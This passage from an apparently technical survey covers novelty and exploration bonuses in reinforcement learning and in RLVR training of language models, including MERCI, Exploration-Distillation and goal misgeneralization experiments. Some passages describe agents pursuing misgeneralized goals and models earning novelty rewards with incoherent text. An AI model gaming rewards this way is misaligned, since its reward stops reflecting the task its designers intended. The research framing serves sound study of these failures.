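Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO in a small map with a goal at the top and a corridor along the bottom. The goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends there. In each episode, dots appear at new random places in the corridor, so they keep producing an RND bonus. Over five runs, the agent with plain RND was distracted by the dots and did worse than an agent without any bonus. EIPO did better than both. Its α fell for roughly the first 500,000 steps, levelled off as the agent found the goal, and rose after about a million steps.

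The comparison covered 61 Atari games, with at least five runs of each method per game. The main measure is the probability that one method scores higher than another. RND had a 0.49 probability of beating PPO without a bonus, so on average the bonus made almost no difference. EIPO had a 0.65 probability of beating PPO and a 0.59 probability of beating a version of RND whose bonus fades linearly. Tuning the bonus weight separately for each of a selection of games did not bring plain RND up to EIPO's level. This suggests that the weight needs to change during training. In some games, such as *Carnival*, α fell late in training instead of rising.

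Most of these games don't need much exploration, so Chen and colleagues also did a separate analysis of the games where RND beat PPO alone. They measured scores relative to PPO alone.

| Method | Mean score relative to PPO | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| RND | 385 | 86 to 757 |
| RND with a fading bonus | 384 | 84 to 753 |
| RND with normalised task rewards | 427 | 87 to 852 |
| EIPO | 436 | 109 to 875 |

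The means are probably so large because PPO alone scores almost nothing in a few of these games. The intervals overlap almost completely, so EIPO shows neither a clear gain nor a loss where exploration matters most. Its advantage comes mainly from games where the bonus would otherwise interfere with the task. Early tests with the intrinsic curiosity module gave less consistent gains, and Chen and colleagues say the settings for α may depend on the bonus.

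Forbes and colleagues point out that EIPO also has no general guarantee in practice, because it compares the mixed policy with the current task policy, not the best possible one. This could matter when the reward is deceptive. If the task policy has settled on a decoy worth 1, a mixed policy that skips the decoy to explore earns less task reward, so α rises and pushes it towards the decoy too. The condition would then stop the exploration needed to find something better, as well as pointless wandering.

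### Separate values and separate policies

Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, argue against adding the bonus to the reward. The sum changes as the bonus fades, so the value estimate has to keep adjusting. Old bonuses also persist in the estimate, which can leave an agent going back and forth between neighbouring states. Changing the weight of the bonus affects only future rewards, not the values the agent has already learned.

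They learn two values for each action instead, Q for the task and U for the bonus, and combine them only when the agent chooses:

action value = Q(s, a) + κU(s, a)

Suppose heading for the goal has Q = 0.9 and U = 0.1, and exploring a side room has Q = 0.3 and U = 0.5. With κ = 2, the side room scores 1.3 and the goal 1.1, so the agent explores. Setting κ to 0 makes the agent head for the goal without further training. The designer can therefore let the agent explore for as long as seems useful and then turn exploration off.

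This works fully only if Q estimates the return of an agent that pursues the task from then on, as in Q-learning. If Q estimates the return of the current policy, which still explores some of the time, it can undervalue a route that the agent rarely completes. RND also uses two value estimates, but it trains one policy on their sum, so the bonus for wandering can still outweigh the reward for finishing the task.

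For policy gradients, the equivalent is to train two policies, one that explores and one that learns the task from the explorer's data. The task policy never receives a bonus, so the bonus can't change which task policy is best. But the policy gradient is an average over the policy's own episodes, so the program has to reweight the explorer's episodes to correct for the difference between the two policies. If the task policy picks the right action 90% of the time and the explorer 50%, an episode with 20 right choices in a row gets a weight of 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000, which makes the updates extremely noisy. Training a separate explorer for a language model has the same problem.

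Keeping the two policies close reduces the noise but limits how far the explorer can go. Chen and colleagues tested a 2021 method by Schäfer and colleagues that penalises the explorer for differing from the task policy, adapting it to use their own bonus. In the games where RND beat PPO, the adapted method scored only 1.54 relative to PPO, compared with 385 for RND. Of these remedies, it most clearly protects the task by giving up nearly all the exploration. This result may not apply to the original method.

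### When a bonus cannot change the best policy

Some tasks need none of these remedies. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) prove this for a memory task in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. The agent sees ten symbols in a fixed order and then has to repeat them in reverse, and the first mistake ends the episode. One version gives a reward of 1/10 immediately after each correct symbol, and the other gives the same total reward when the episode ends.

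Their proposition covers any bonus that is never negative and depends only on the observations so far. However large the weight on such a bonus, the best policies for the task plus the bonus are the same as for the task alone. The proof compares two runs that start with the same ten symbols. The agent's answers don't affect what it sees, except that a mistake ends the episode. The run with more correct answers therefore contains every step of the shorter run and more, so its total bonus is at least as large. Its task return is also larger, so no policy can gain bonus by giving up task reward.

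In the version that gives the reward at the end, γ must also be large enough. Another correct answer raises the reward from τ/10 to (τ + 1)/10 but delays it by one step, so the agent gains only if γ(τ + 1) > τ. This condition is strictest at the last symbol, where τ = 9 and γ must exceed 0.9.

This is the opposite of the wandering example, where finishing the task ends the bonuses. The result is narrow because the proof only covers tasks where the agent can't choose what it sees. Such tasks leave nothing to explore, so a bonus can't help much, and in the experiments two episodic bonuses changed success rates by at most 0.08.

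Malegaonkar and colleagues also show that a small reward can badly disrupt training without changing the best policy. In another task, the agent has to find an invisible path across a grid, and each wrong step sends it back to the start. They added a tiny reward for re-entering known tiles. Collecting it forever would be worth at most 0.156, compared with 1 for reaching the goal, so it is well below the wandering threshold. Without a novelty bonus, adding the tiny reward still cut the share of test episodes in which the five kinds of network with memory reached the goal from 14–20% to 2–7%. With a novelty bonus, the two strongest networks reached the goal in 53–62% of episodes, about the same as with the bonus and no tiny reward.

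A bonus can also lower the success rate when the task reward already guides the agent well. When Malegaonkar and colleagues rewarded the agent for each step forward along the path, the average success rate was 49% without a bonus and 39% with E3B, which rewards novelty at every step. With NovelD, which rewards only some first visits within an episode, it was 51%.

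## Novelty bonuses in training language models to reason

Several research groups have recently added novelty bonuses to the training of large language models, where the sparse reward is a correct answer to a maths or programming problem. The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It starts with a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text, and repeats these steps:

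1. The model writes a group of solutions to one problem, often 16.
2. A checker program marks each solution 1 or 0, by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average mark from each mark and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. A policy-gradient update makes each solution more or less likely in proportion to the result.

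A common version is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), and DAPO is a later refinement of it. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct solution gets about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every solution gets zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model therefore gets no learning signal from the problems that most need new reasoning.

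### States and stepping stones in text

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe this training in the usual reinforcement learning terms. The state is the problem plus the text written so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and an episode is a whole solution. The reward normally comes only at the end, and the discount γ is usually 1.

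A stepping stone here is a partial solution that makes the answer easier to reach, such as a substitution that turns a hard equation into a quadratic. The checker gives no reward for it if the final answer is wrong. If a solution needs five such steps and the model takes each with probability 0.1, only about one sample in 100,000 succeeds. This is the same as the corridor problem, except that a pretrained model is already likely to take many useful steps.

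The environment adds no randomness, because appending a given token always produces the same text, but the model can still produce its own noise by writing strange text. The wandering threshold from the previous section, (1 − γ)R, is zero when γ = 1, so a fixed bonus for every token would reward the model for writing up to the length limit. Most of the methods below avoid this by giving each solution a single bonus.

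### How sampling narrows

Researchers measure the spread of a model's solutions with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on the first and lowers it to zero on the second. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found this kind of narrowing during training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base with GRPO and compared each run with the same number of samples from the untrained model. The trained models solved problems faster at first but eventually solved fewer of the training problems. They also gave fewer distinct answers to problems they had not yet solved. Unsolved problems produce no reward signal, so the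 narrowing must have spread from the solved ones through the shared weights.

One alternative to a novelty bonus is *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a small controller to insert steering tokens that push the model to approach a problem from different angles. The paper reports better results than existing RLVR methods on maths and code.

### Novelty in the model's hidden states

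Nearly every long text is unique, so an exact count would register each solution as new, as it does each screen of *Freeway*. Most methods instead describe a text by the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes as it reads. These serve the same purpose as the behaviour characterisation in novelty search.

*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes MERCI, which applies the Coin Flip Network to these states. A second copy of the starting model reads each solution, and a small network on top of it estimates 1/n at every token, where n is the pseudo-count of the text up to that token.

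Zhang and colleagues add these values before taking the square root, because the next state is certain and only the reward is uncertain. For 100 tokens with a variance of 1 each, the bonus is √100 = 10, whereas adding the square roots would give 100. Their final formula also divides the sum by the solution's length, so a longer solution doesn't get a larger bonus just for its length.

The program then filters the bonus by keeping only the tokens with the highest values, discarding isolated ones, and removing content unrelated to the task, such as needless code in a maths solution. It standardises the bonus within each group, sets negative values to zero, and caps its effect at a fraction α of the size of the solution's original training signal. With α = 0.2, a correct solution at +1.73 can rise to at most 2.08, and a wrong one at −0.58 to at most −0.46. If every solution in the group is wrong,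 the original signal and the cap are both zero, so MERCI gives no direct push to explore on the problems where the model most needs it.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems. The table shows pass@256 on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. It also shows the average pass@k over six test sets with different values of k.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six |
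|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 53.3 | 60.5 |
| GRPO | 76.7 | 50.0 | 65.8 |
| GRPO with MERCI | 80.0 | 60.0 | 67.4 |
| DAPO | 76.7 | 56.7 | 66.9 |
| DAPO with MERCI | 83.3 | 60.0 | 69.0 |

One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the ten-point gain over GRPO on the 2025 exam equals three more problems solved. The average chance that a single sample is correct also rose, from 40.5% to 42.2% with GRPO and from 42.2% to 44.9% with DAPO.

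They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries and tested it on Spider, a set of databases it had not trained on. Its pass@16 was 94.6 before training, 82.9 after GRPO and 85.6 after GRPO with MERCI, so the bonus recovered less than a quarter of the drop.

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, use a simpler measure, which needs no extra network. They average the last layer's hidden states over a solution to get a vector h, and pay

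h⊤ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼ⊤

where I is the identity matrix, λ is a small constant, and the sum on the right runs over all solutions in the group. The bonus is small if many solutions point in the same direction as h. Suppose λ = 1 and all vectors have length 1. If seven of eight solutions point one way and the eighth is at right angles to them, each of the seven earns 1/8 and the eighth earns 1/2.

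This method compares a solution with the rest of its group, as novelty search compares a candidate with its population, but it keeps no archive of earlier solutions. So a strategy that the model has used in thousands of earlier groups looks new whenever only one solution in the current group uses it.

Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct this way, and it did as well on AIME 2024 with 80 samples as the GRPO-trained model did with 256. On the three maths datasets they tested, GRPO usually raised pass@k for small k, but only exploration kept pass@k at or above the untrained model's level for large k.

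*ExTra* (2026) measures novelty by the distance between sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a ready-made network computes for whole sentences. Some other bonuses reward improbable tokens, but Yang and colleagues warn that a model can earn these with incoherent text. They add that a model can also write many versions of a solution that all follow the same strategy. They also say that no existing work had compared the intrinsic-motivation methods they list on a shared benchmark.

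### Novelty in the final answer

Song and colleagues count answers instead of texts. If the model has given answer a to problem x on N(x,a) occasions, the bonus is

min(1, 1/√N(x,a))

Counting answers is practical because the untrained models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per training problem on average, even over many samples. To stop the model from simply writing odd answers, the update applies only to the reasoning, not to the final answer.

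The answer corresponds to the robot's final position in Lehman and Stanley's maze. Two proofs that reach the same answer count as the same behaviour, however different they are, and a yes-or-no question allows only two behaviours.

The plain bonus helped the models solve more training problems but did not reliably improve their test scores. Song and colleagues suspect that repeated wrong answers caused this. A count bonus is meant for uncertain rewards, where trying again can give new information, but a checker marks the same answer the same way every time. So they subtract a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus for its first three appearances, nothing for the fourth, and a penalty after that. Another version penalises repeated answers within the latest group. Both versions beat GRPO on nearly all the pass@k measures in maths tests, for k from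 1 to 32, averaged over three runs.

### Agents that have to find things

Counting makes more sense when a language model acts in an environment with places to visit. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in ScienceWorld, a text-based game of school science experiments, where the agent must turn on a red light bulb that is not in the starting room. An agent trained with GRPO keeps trying to use the bulb in the starting room and never looks elsewhere. Finding the right room is a stepping stone, and the agent can't know from pretraining which room it is.

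EMPO² keeps a list of distinct states and gives a bonus of 1/n for each new observation, where n is the number of similar past states. After each episode, the model also writes short tips, such as that the circuit still lacks a battery. Later episodes include relevant tips in the prompt, and part of the training teaches the model to act the same way without them.

Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ScienceWorld, where scores run from −100 to 100. They report average scores of −61.3 without training, 33.2 with GRPO and 75.9 with EMPO². On one circuit-building task, the score rose from 15.1 with GRPO to 94.3. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the success rate rose from 66.1% to 76.9%. In all these tests, the agents acted without tips.

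The gains are large, but they don't show how much the bonus contributed. Liu and colleagues removed the two kinds of training that use tips and found that both mattered. The only separate effect they report for the bonus is that the agent's actions stayed more random with it.

### Exploration-Distillation

The methods above add the bonus to the reward of the model that the designer wants to keep. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, argue that this is a mistake. A maths checker tests a small part of what a language model has learned, so the model could forget most of Wikipedia and still earn a high reward. If the search for novelty damages abilities that the checker doesn't test, the reward doesn't fall, so training doesn't correct the damage.

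Their method, Exploration-Distillation, trains two copies of the model, an explorer and a student. The explorer's reward is

r = c + λ × novelty × [1 if correct, otherwise 0] + length penalty

where c is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and the penalty, between −1 and 0, applies to solutions close to the length limit. The novelty term is the RND error, computed on hidden states from three depths of the explorer and averaged over the solution's tokens. These states come from the model in training, so a solution may look newer partly because the model itself has changed.

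Punjwani and Goldblum give the bonus only to correct solutions because training became unstable when they gave it to all of them. If every solution got the bonus and λ were 2, a wrong solution with novelty 1.5 would get a reward of −1 + 3 = 2, and a correct one with novelty 0.2 would get only 1.4. The model could then increase its reward by writing novel nonsense. Under their rule, every correct solution gets a higher reward than every wrong one, whatever λ is.

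However, the bonus provides no signal on problems the explorer never solves. A method called i-MENTOR instead adds an RND-style bonus only to incorrect solutions, according to Yang and colleagues. That gives the model a signal when every sample fails, but it carries the risk that Punjwani and Goldblum describe.

One round of Exploration-Distillation works as follows:

1. The explorer starts from the base model and trains for 200 updates with DAPO and the bonus.
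2. A filter keeps solutions that have the correct answer, finish within the token limit and contain no repetition loops.
3. From these, the program keeps only the shortest solution to each problem, up to 500 in total.
4. The student, also starting from the base model, trains to imitate these solutions.
5. The student then trains for 100 updates with DAPO and the correctness reward alone.

Several explorers can run in parallel, and the student can become the starting point for another round. The student never receives a bonus. It only has to imitate solutions that already passed the filter, which also avoids the reweighting that makes it hard to train one policy on another's episodes.

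The table gives pass@1 and pass@64, in per cent, averaged over five maths benchmarks. Every row except the fourfold one uses 300 updates of reinforcement learning. The imitation step is additional, but short.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO, four times as many updates | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
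| DAPO with the bonus added directly | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
| Exploration-Distillation, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
| Exploration-Distillation, several rounds | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

Punjwani and Goldblum give results for seven values of k and three models, but two rows need an explanation before anyone relies on them. In all 21 cases, the fourfold row is within 0.01 points of the midpoint between DAPO and one round of Exploration-Distillation, and the direct-bonus row is just as close to the point three quarters of the way from the untrained model to DAPO. Separate training runs should not line up like that. The comparison with plain DAPO at equal compute does not depend on either row.

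Adding the bonus directly also lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and instruction-following below those of the untrained model, but the student avoided this loss. Punjwani and Goldblum show the drops in charts and call them modest, but expect larger ones with longer training. Zhang and colleagues and Tuyls and colleagues report gains from direct bonuses on maths and database queries, which would not reveal such losses.

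In tests on Qwen3-1.7B, the method needed both filtering and further training to beat DAPO on AIME 2024. DAPO scored 50.1% and the full method 52.8%. Imitating unfiltered solutions and then training with DAPO gave 49.8%, as did imitating filtered ones without further training. The choice of novelty measure mattered less. Averaged over five benchmarks, the method scored 48.9% with RND, 48.1% with a version of Tuyls and colleagues' bonus, and 47.4% with the mean distance to the 16 nearest neighbours among 4,096 recent correct solutions, which is nearly the novelty search score. DAPO averaged 45.6%.

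Three quite different bonuses all beat DAPO, so much of the gain may come from the cycle of filtering, imitation and retraining. An explorer with λ = 0 would separate the effect of the bonus from that of the cycle, but the table of explorer weights only covers λ = 0.25 to λ = 2.

A more diverse explorer did not always produce a more diverse student. At λ = 2 the explorer gave 23.6 distinct answers per AIME problem, but its student gave only 7.9, fewer than the untrained model's 8.9. An AIME problem has one correct answer, so at least 22 of the explorer's 23.6 were wrong. A better measure is the number of distinct approaches, which Punjwani and Goldblum estimated with a classifier that judges whether two solutions use the same approach. The ratio of distinct approaches to solutions rose from 0.100 in the untrained model to 0.143 after several rounds, and fell slightly with DAPO.

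### New solutions or wider sampling

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that every reasoning path in an RLVR-trained model was already in the base model. On this view, training only changes how often the model uses each path, and a novelty bonus only keeps more of them in use.

A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so calling a solution "already present" in the base model is meaningful only with a limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* offers a workable test, which compares the base and trained models at the same large number of samples. If the trained model solves problems that the base model doesn't, training has extended its reasoning.

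Exploration-Distillation goes some way towards passing this test, raising pass@64 for Qwen3-1.7B from 73.8% to 83.0%. But the same gain could come from sampling more widely among solutions the base model could already write. If the base model solves a problem once in 200 tries, its pass@64 is 27%. Raising the rate to one in 20 lifts pass@64 to 96% without any new solutions. The base model's score rose by 3.2 points when the number of samples doubled from 32 to 64, and each doubling added less than the one before. It would probably need more than 500 samples to reach 83%, so a comparison at 64 samples cannot show whether the trained model finds solutions the base model could not write.

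At 256 samples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with GRPO and MERCI's bonus solved 18 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, against 16 before training, and 24 of the 30 from 2024, against 21. Zhang and colleagues tested Spider only up to 16 samples, where the bonus left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well below its untrained level. Wider sampling can help without any training. Tuyls and colleagues used their novelty measure to choose varied solutions from a large pool before checking them, which made the checker over 50% more efficient for Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct on four sets of problems. They also found that training with the bonus produced solutions that scored as much more novel under the base model. This is better evidence of change, though unusual wording can have the same effect.

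A stricter test uses problems that the base model repeatedly fails, such as the set Song and colleagues built from problems it failed 512 times in a row. The base model may still be able to solve some of these, since a model that solves a problem once in 200 tries on average has about an 8% chance of failing it 512 times in a row. The bonuses in MERCI and Exploration-Distillation are zero when every solution in a group is wrong, so any help they give on such problems has to come from what the model learns on problems it can already sometimes solve.

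A designer who wants wider sampling can train for it without measuring novelty. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, optimise pass@k directly. Before a correction that reduces noise, a correct solution receives credit equal to the chance that k − 1 others drawn from its group are all wrong. With 16 solutions and k = 4, that credit is 1 for a lone correct solution and 0.48 for each of four correct ones. Training therefore puts less weight on problems the model already solves reliably. Their method beat GRPO and an entropy-based exploration method on maths problems. It has no bonus weight to tune against the task reward, but it gives no credit when all 16 solutions are wrong.

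## What a policy learns from a bonus and what remains without it

Exploration-Distillation discards its explorers and keeps a student that never received a bonus. Most other methods keep the policy trained with the bonus and evaluate it by its task reward. After training, that policy no longer receives the bonus but still acts on what it learned.

### Reward and learned goal

Training an agent on novelty bonuses with a policy gradient doesn't guarantee that the agent will want novelty. The return only scales the updates that make actions more or less likely, so training doesn't copy the reward formula into the network as a goal. The LessWrong post *Two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* discusses Alex Turner's claim that reward is not the optimization target, which is based on this idea.

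Suppose every training maze has one red door, and the exit is always behind it. A policy that heads for exits and a policy that heads for red doors take the same actions and earn the same returns, so the reward doesn't favour either. The trained policy's learned goal is whatever it actually pursues, and an observer can identify that goal only in a maze where the exit is not behind the red door.

Whether a policy has reward as its goal or was only trained by it matters mainly in new situations. In its training environment, a policy that maximises reward exactly acts the same either way. Some agents also receive their latest reward as an input and could learn to act on it directly.

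Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on the video game *CoinRun*, where it starts at the left of a level and its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. The levels varied during training, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still played competently but generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the training reward.

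The value network, which estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions just in front of the end wall. But when the experimenters let the agent pass through that wall, it ran straight through in all 114 cases where it got that far. High value estimates for a place are therefore weak evidence that the policy aims for it.

Varying the coin's position in training largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the training levels was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in a level. *CoinRun* (2023) shows that counting collected coins isn't enough to tell whether an agent is seeking them. Its agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, but it was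 running to the right and picking up coins on the way.

Langosco and colleagues' *Keys and Chests* experiment is the closest precedent for a novelty bonus. The agent moves through a maze, collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens with one. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Half of the keys were useless, and the delay lowered the agent's discounted return. Sometimes it also tried to collect the pictures of keys in the inventory display.

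Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys partly because collecting keys happens more often than opening chests. The keys themselves earned no reward. A novelty bonus directly rewards the intermediate step, so an agent should learn that step as a goal at least as easily.

### What a bonus could leave behind

A bonus could leave three kinds of behaviour in a policy:

- Habits are particular actions, such as turning left out of the first room or picking up keys, that the policy repeats because they once earned a bonus, whether or not they still lead to anything new.
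- Exploring as a means is a general routine. The policy searches unfamiliar places while it doesn't know where the reward is, and stops once it does.
- Seeking novelty as an end means going to unfamiliar things even when they can't help with the task, and giving up some task reward to do so.

The last of these describes what the agent will give up for novelty, not what it feels. One network could also learn a mixture of the three. They can look the same during training. For example, if the reward is hidden at the end of a new corridor, a policy with any of them may walk down it.

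A policy can learn to explore as a means to reward without a bonus. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained the language model Llama 3.2 3B on task reward alone to choose among three levers with unknown payout rates. The rates stayed the same for a random number of episodes and then changed. The model could read its recent actions and rewards, so it could use what it found in one episode during the next. The table compares its reward with that of two standard strategies, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, which samples a plausible payout rate for each lever based on the results so far and pulls the lever with the highest sample. A score of 0 matches random choice, and 1 matches always knowing the best lever.

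| Mean episodes before the rates change | ε-greedy | Thompson sampling | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 1 | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.04 |

The scores in the bottom row are all about zero, as expected when nothing from one episode applies to the next. They show that exploration had no value there, but not that the agent stopped exploring. Scores also rose with the length of the model's memory, from −0.05 with 32 tokens of history to 0.55 with 64 and 0.79 with 256.

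Rentschler and Roberts then trained the model to value only the current episode, which should remove any reason to explore for later gain. In the lever task it still explored, and its reward hardly fell. They attribute this to something like Thompson sampling. While the model has little evidence, its choices vary erratically with the details of its history, and they become steadier as evidence accumulates. In a grid world where the agent has to find a goal without falling into holes, valuing later episodes raised the score from 0.41 to 0.67. That difference is better evidence that the model explores to gain reward later.

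The evidence is limited because the model learned from a fixed set of random actions instead of from its own play, and before each test the experimenters filled its memory with more random actions. Some of the exploring had therefore already happened before the model made its first choice.

Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, get exploration from a different objective. They score a policy by its expected best return over M tries, given uncertainty about the returns. Suppose a safe lever always pays 0.5, while an untested lever either always pays 1, with probability 0.4, or always pays 0. With one try, the safe lever is better. With two tries, pulling each lever once gives an expected best result of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the policy has to choose independently on each try, it does best by picking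 the untested lever 40% of the time, which gives an expected best result of 0.58. The resulting PPO variant explored without a bonus in the MinAtar and Craftax game environments.

In both studies, exploration has value only because the agent can use what it finds. Training on task reward alone discourages useless exploration because such exploration lowers the agent's reward. A novelty bonus rewards useless exploration too. If entering an unfamiliar room earns a bonus of 0.1 and the detour reduces task reward by 0.05, training favours the detour even when the room is empty.

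### What the policy can observe

Whether a policy keeps habits or something more general once the bonus is gone probably depends on whether it can detect what is new. The argument below is based on how the bonuses work, and no experiment described here has tested it directly.

Lifelong novelty depends on a table of counts or the weights of a predictor, and the policy normally receives neither as input. It therefore can't learn the rule "go where the count is low", only that a particular corridor, or places that look like it, recently gave a high bonus. This means a lifelong bonus should mostly teach habits, which further training reinforces less as the bonus fades. The RND agents that stopped repeating familiar interactions fit this pattern.

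An agent with memory can work out episodic novelty for itself, because that novelty depends only on what has happened since the episode began. Stanton and Clune's agent didn't need memory, since it received a map of the tiles it had touched. An agent that follows the rule "go where I haven't been yet" also earns the same kind of bonus throughout training, so the policy has time to learn the rule.

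But an episodic bonus doesn't necessarily teach that rule. If every episode uses the same maze, the agent can collect the whole bonus by memorising one tour, without learning to recognise what is new, just as the *CoinRun* agent didn't need to learn to recognise the coin. If every episode used a new maze, a memorised tour would be useless, and a policy that keeps track of where it has been would do better.

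| Training | What the policy probably keeps |
|---|---|
| Lifelong bonus | Habits, which may fade as the bonus does |
| Episodic bonus, same environment every time | A memorised tour |
| Episodic bonus, new environments, policy with memory | Seeking unvisited places, possibly as an end |
| Task reward only, recurring environments, policy with memory | Exploring as a means |

The policy would seek whatever the bonus measured, which may not be information. In the alarm environment of Viteri and colleagues, policies that maximise a count bonus choose a flickering display over an informative inspection.

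A lifelong bonus can also leave a policy with a more general habit if many environments share the same features. If doors are always rarer than floor tiles, for example, a policy trained on many mazes could learn to head for doors everywhere. In ordinary mazes, this looks much like an interest in novelty.

### Experiments that changed or removed the bonus

If the designer removes the bonus and freezes the weights, a policy that doesn't take the bonus as an input acts exactly as before. If training continues on the task reward alone, the policy changes. Suppose the value network still predicts a return of 2 from bonuses in an unvisited room. The first time the agent enters without a bonus, the bonus return is 0, so the update scales with 0 − 2 and makes entering less likely. This pressure lasts only until the value network learns to predict 0. After that, training discourages visits only to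 the extent that they lower the task return.

Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, studied a bonus that changed during continued training. They trained a simulated robot arm and a small humanoid for 100,000 episodes each, paying only for errors in predicting the next state. The arm, which had two cubes in front of it, went through these stages:

1. It pushed the cubes around, and after about 15,000 episodes came to prefer the red one.
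2. By about 25,000 episodes it could reliably pick up a cube.
3. From about 40,000 it carried cubes out of the workspace, at a lower height.
4. At around 70,000 it balanced cubes on their edges and corners.
5. After about 80,000 it began moving both cubes at once.

The humanoid learned to balance, walk, sit down and leap backwards, and after about 70,000 episodes it returned to balancing on one foot, with variations. It probably learned to stay upright because an episode ended when it was about to fall, which cut off further bonuses, rather than because staying upright was novel in itself.

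In each case new behaviour overwrote the old as the prediction model improved and the bonus moved elsewhere. Sustained lifting lasted from about 20,000 to 35,000 episodes. This is what should happen to learned behaviours when their reward disappears and training continues. However, each timeline comes from a single run, and Groth and colleagues judged the behaviours partly by watching them.

Groth and colleagues saved a frozen copy of the policy every 100 episodes, which preserved behaviours that continued training erased. They then trained a new policy to lift the red cube, with five of these copies available as ready-made skills. Copies saved between episodes 10,000 and 30,000 helped about as much as extra rewards hand-designed for the task. They also remark that a bonus might leave the final task policy biased towards exploration, but they did not test this.

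Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, came closer to a real withdrawal. They first trained an agent with no task at all, on a bonus of

r = 1/(N(s′) + N(c))

where N(s′) counts visits to the new state and N(c) counts how often the agent has caused the same kind of change in its surroundings. If both counts are 1, as when it opens a rare kind of door, the bonus is 1/2. If the agent steps onto an unvisited cell but has caused that kind of change 500 times, it is 1/501. The counts reset at random moments, because otherwise every bonus would shrink to zero and any policy would be as good as any other.

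The resets happen at random moments because resetting at the start of every episode can teach the agent to keep skipping some states. Suppose an agent starts at A and can go either to D, where it stays, or to B, from which it can move to C and back. Visiting two new states earns a larger bonus than visiting one, so the agent goes to B in every episode and never visits D.

After training an agent in three small grid worlds with keys, doors, balls and boxes, Parisi and colleagues placed it in ten environments, seven of them new. They froze its weights, removed the bonus and ran it for 100 episodes in each. It interacted with objects and reached goals in all ten, and did so more than agents trained on other bonuses. A policy trained on plain state counts did well mainly in familiar kinds of environment. Policies trained on RND, on a curiosity bonus, or on RIDE, which rewards actions by how much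 they change the learned description of the state, did little better than random. Parisi and colleagues explain that the simple rules of these worlds were learned so quickly that the prediction bonuses vanished before the policy could learn to explore.

They repeated the test in Habitat, a simulator with realistic-looking rooms. After training in one apartment, the frozen policy visited more than twice as many distinct positions in new scenes as any other policy.

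This shows that a policy can keep exploring new places after its bonus stops. It can't have learned to explore as a means to task reward, because training had no task. It is unclear whether it sought novelty or had a broad habit of handling keys and doors. Parisi and colleagues wanted the agent to learn that some objects are interesting in themselves, like a doorbell that people still want to press after hundreds of presses. That attraction to a familiar object is close to the opposite of seeking novelty.

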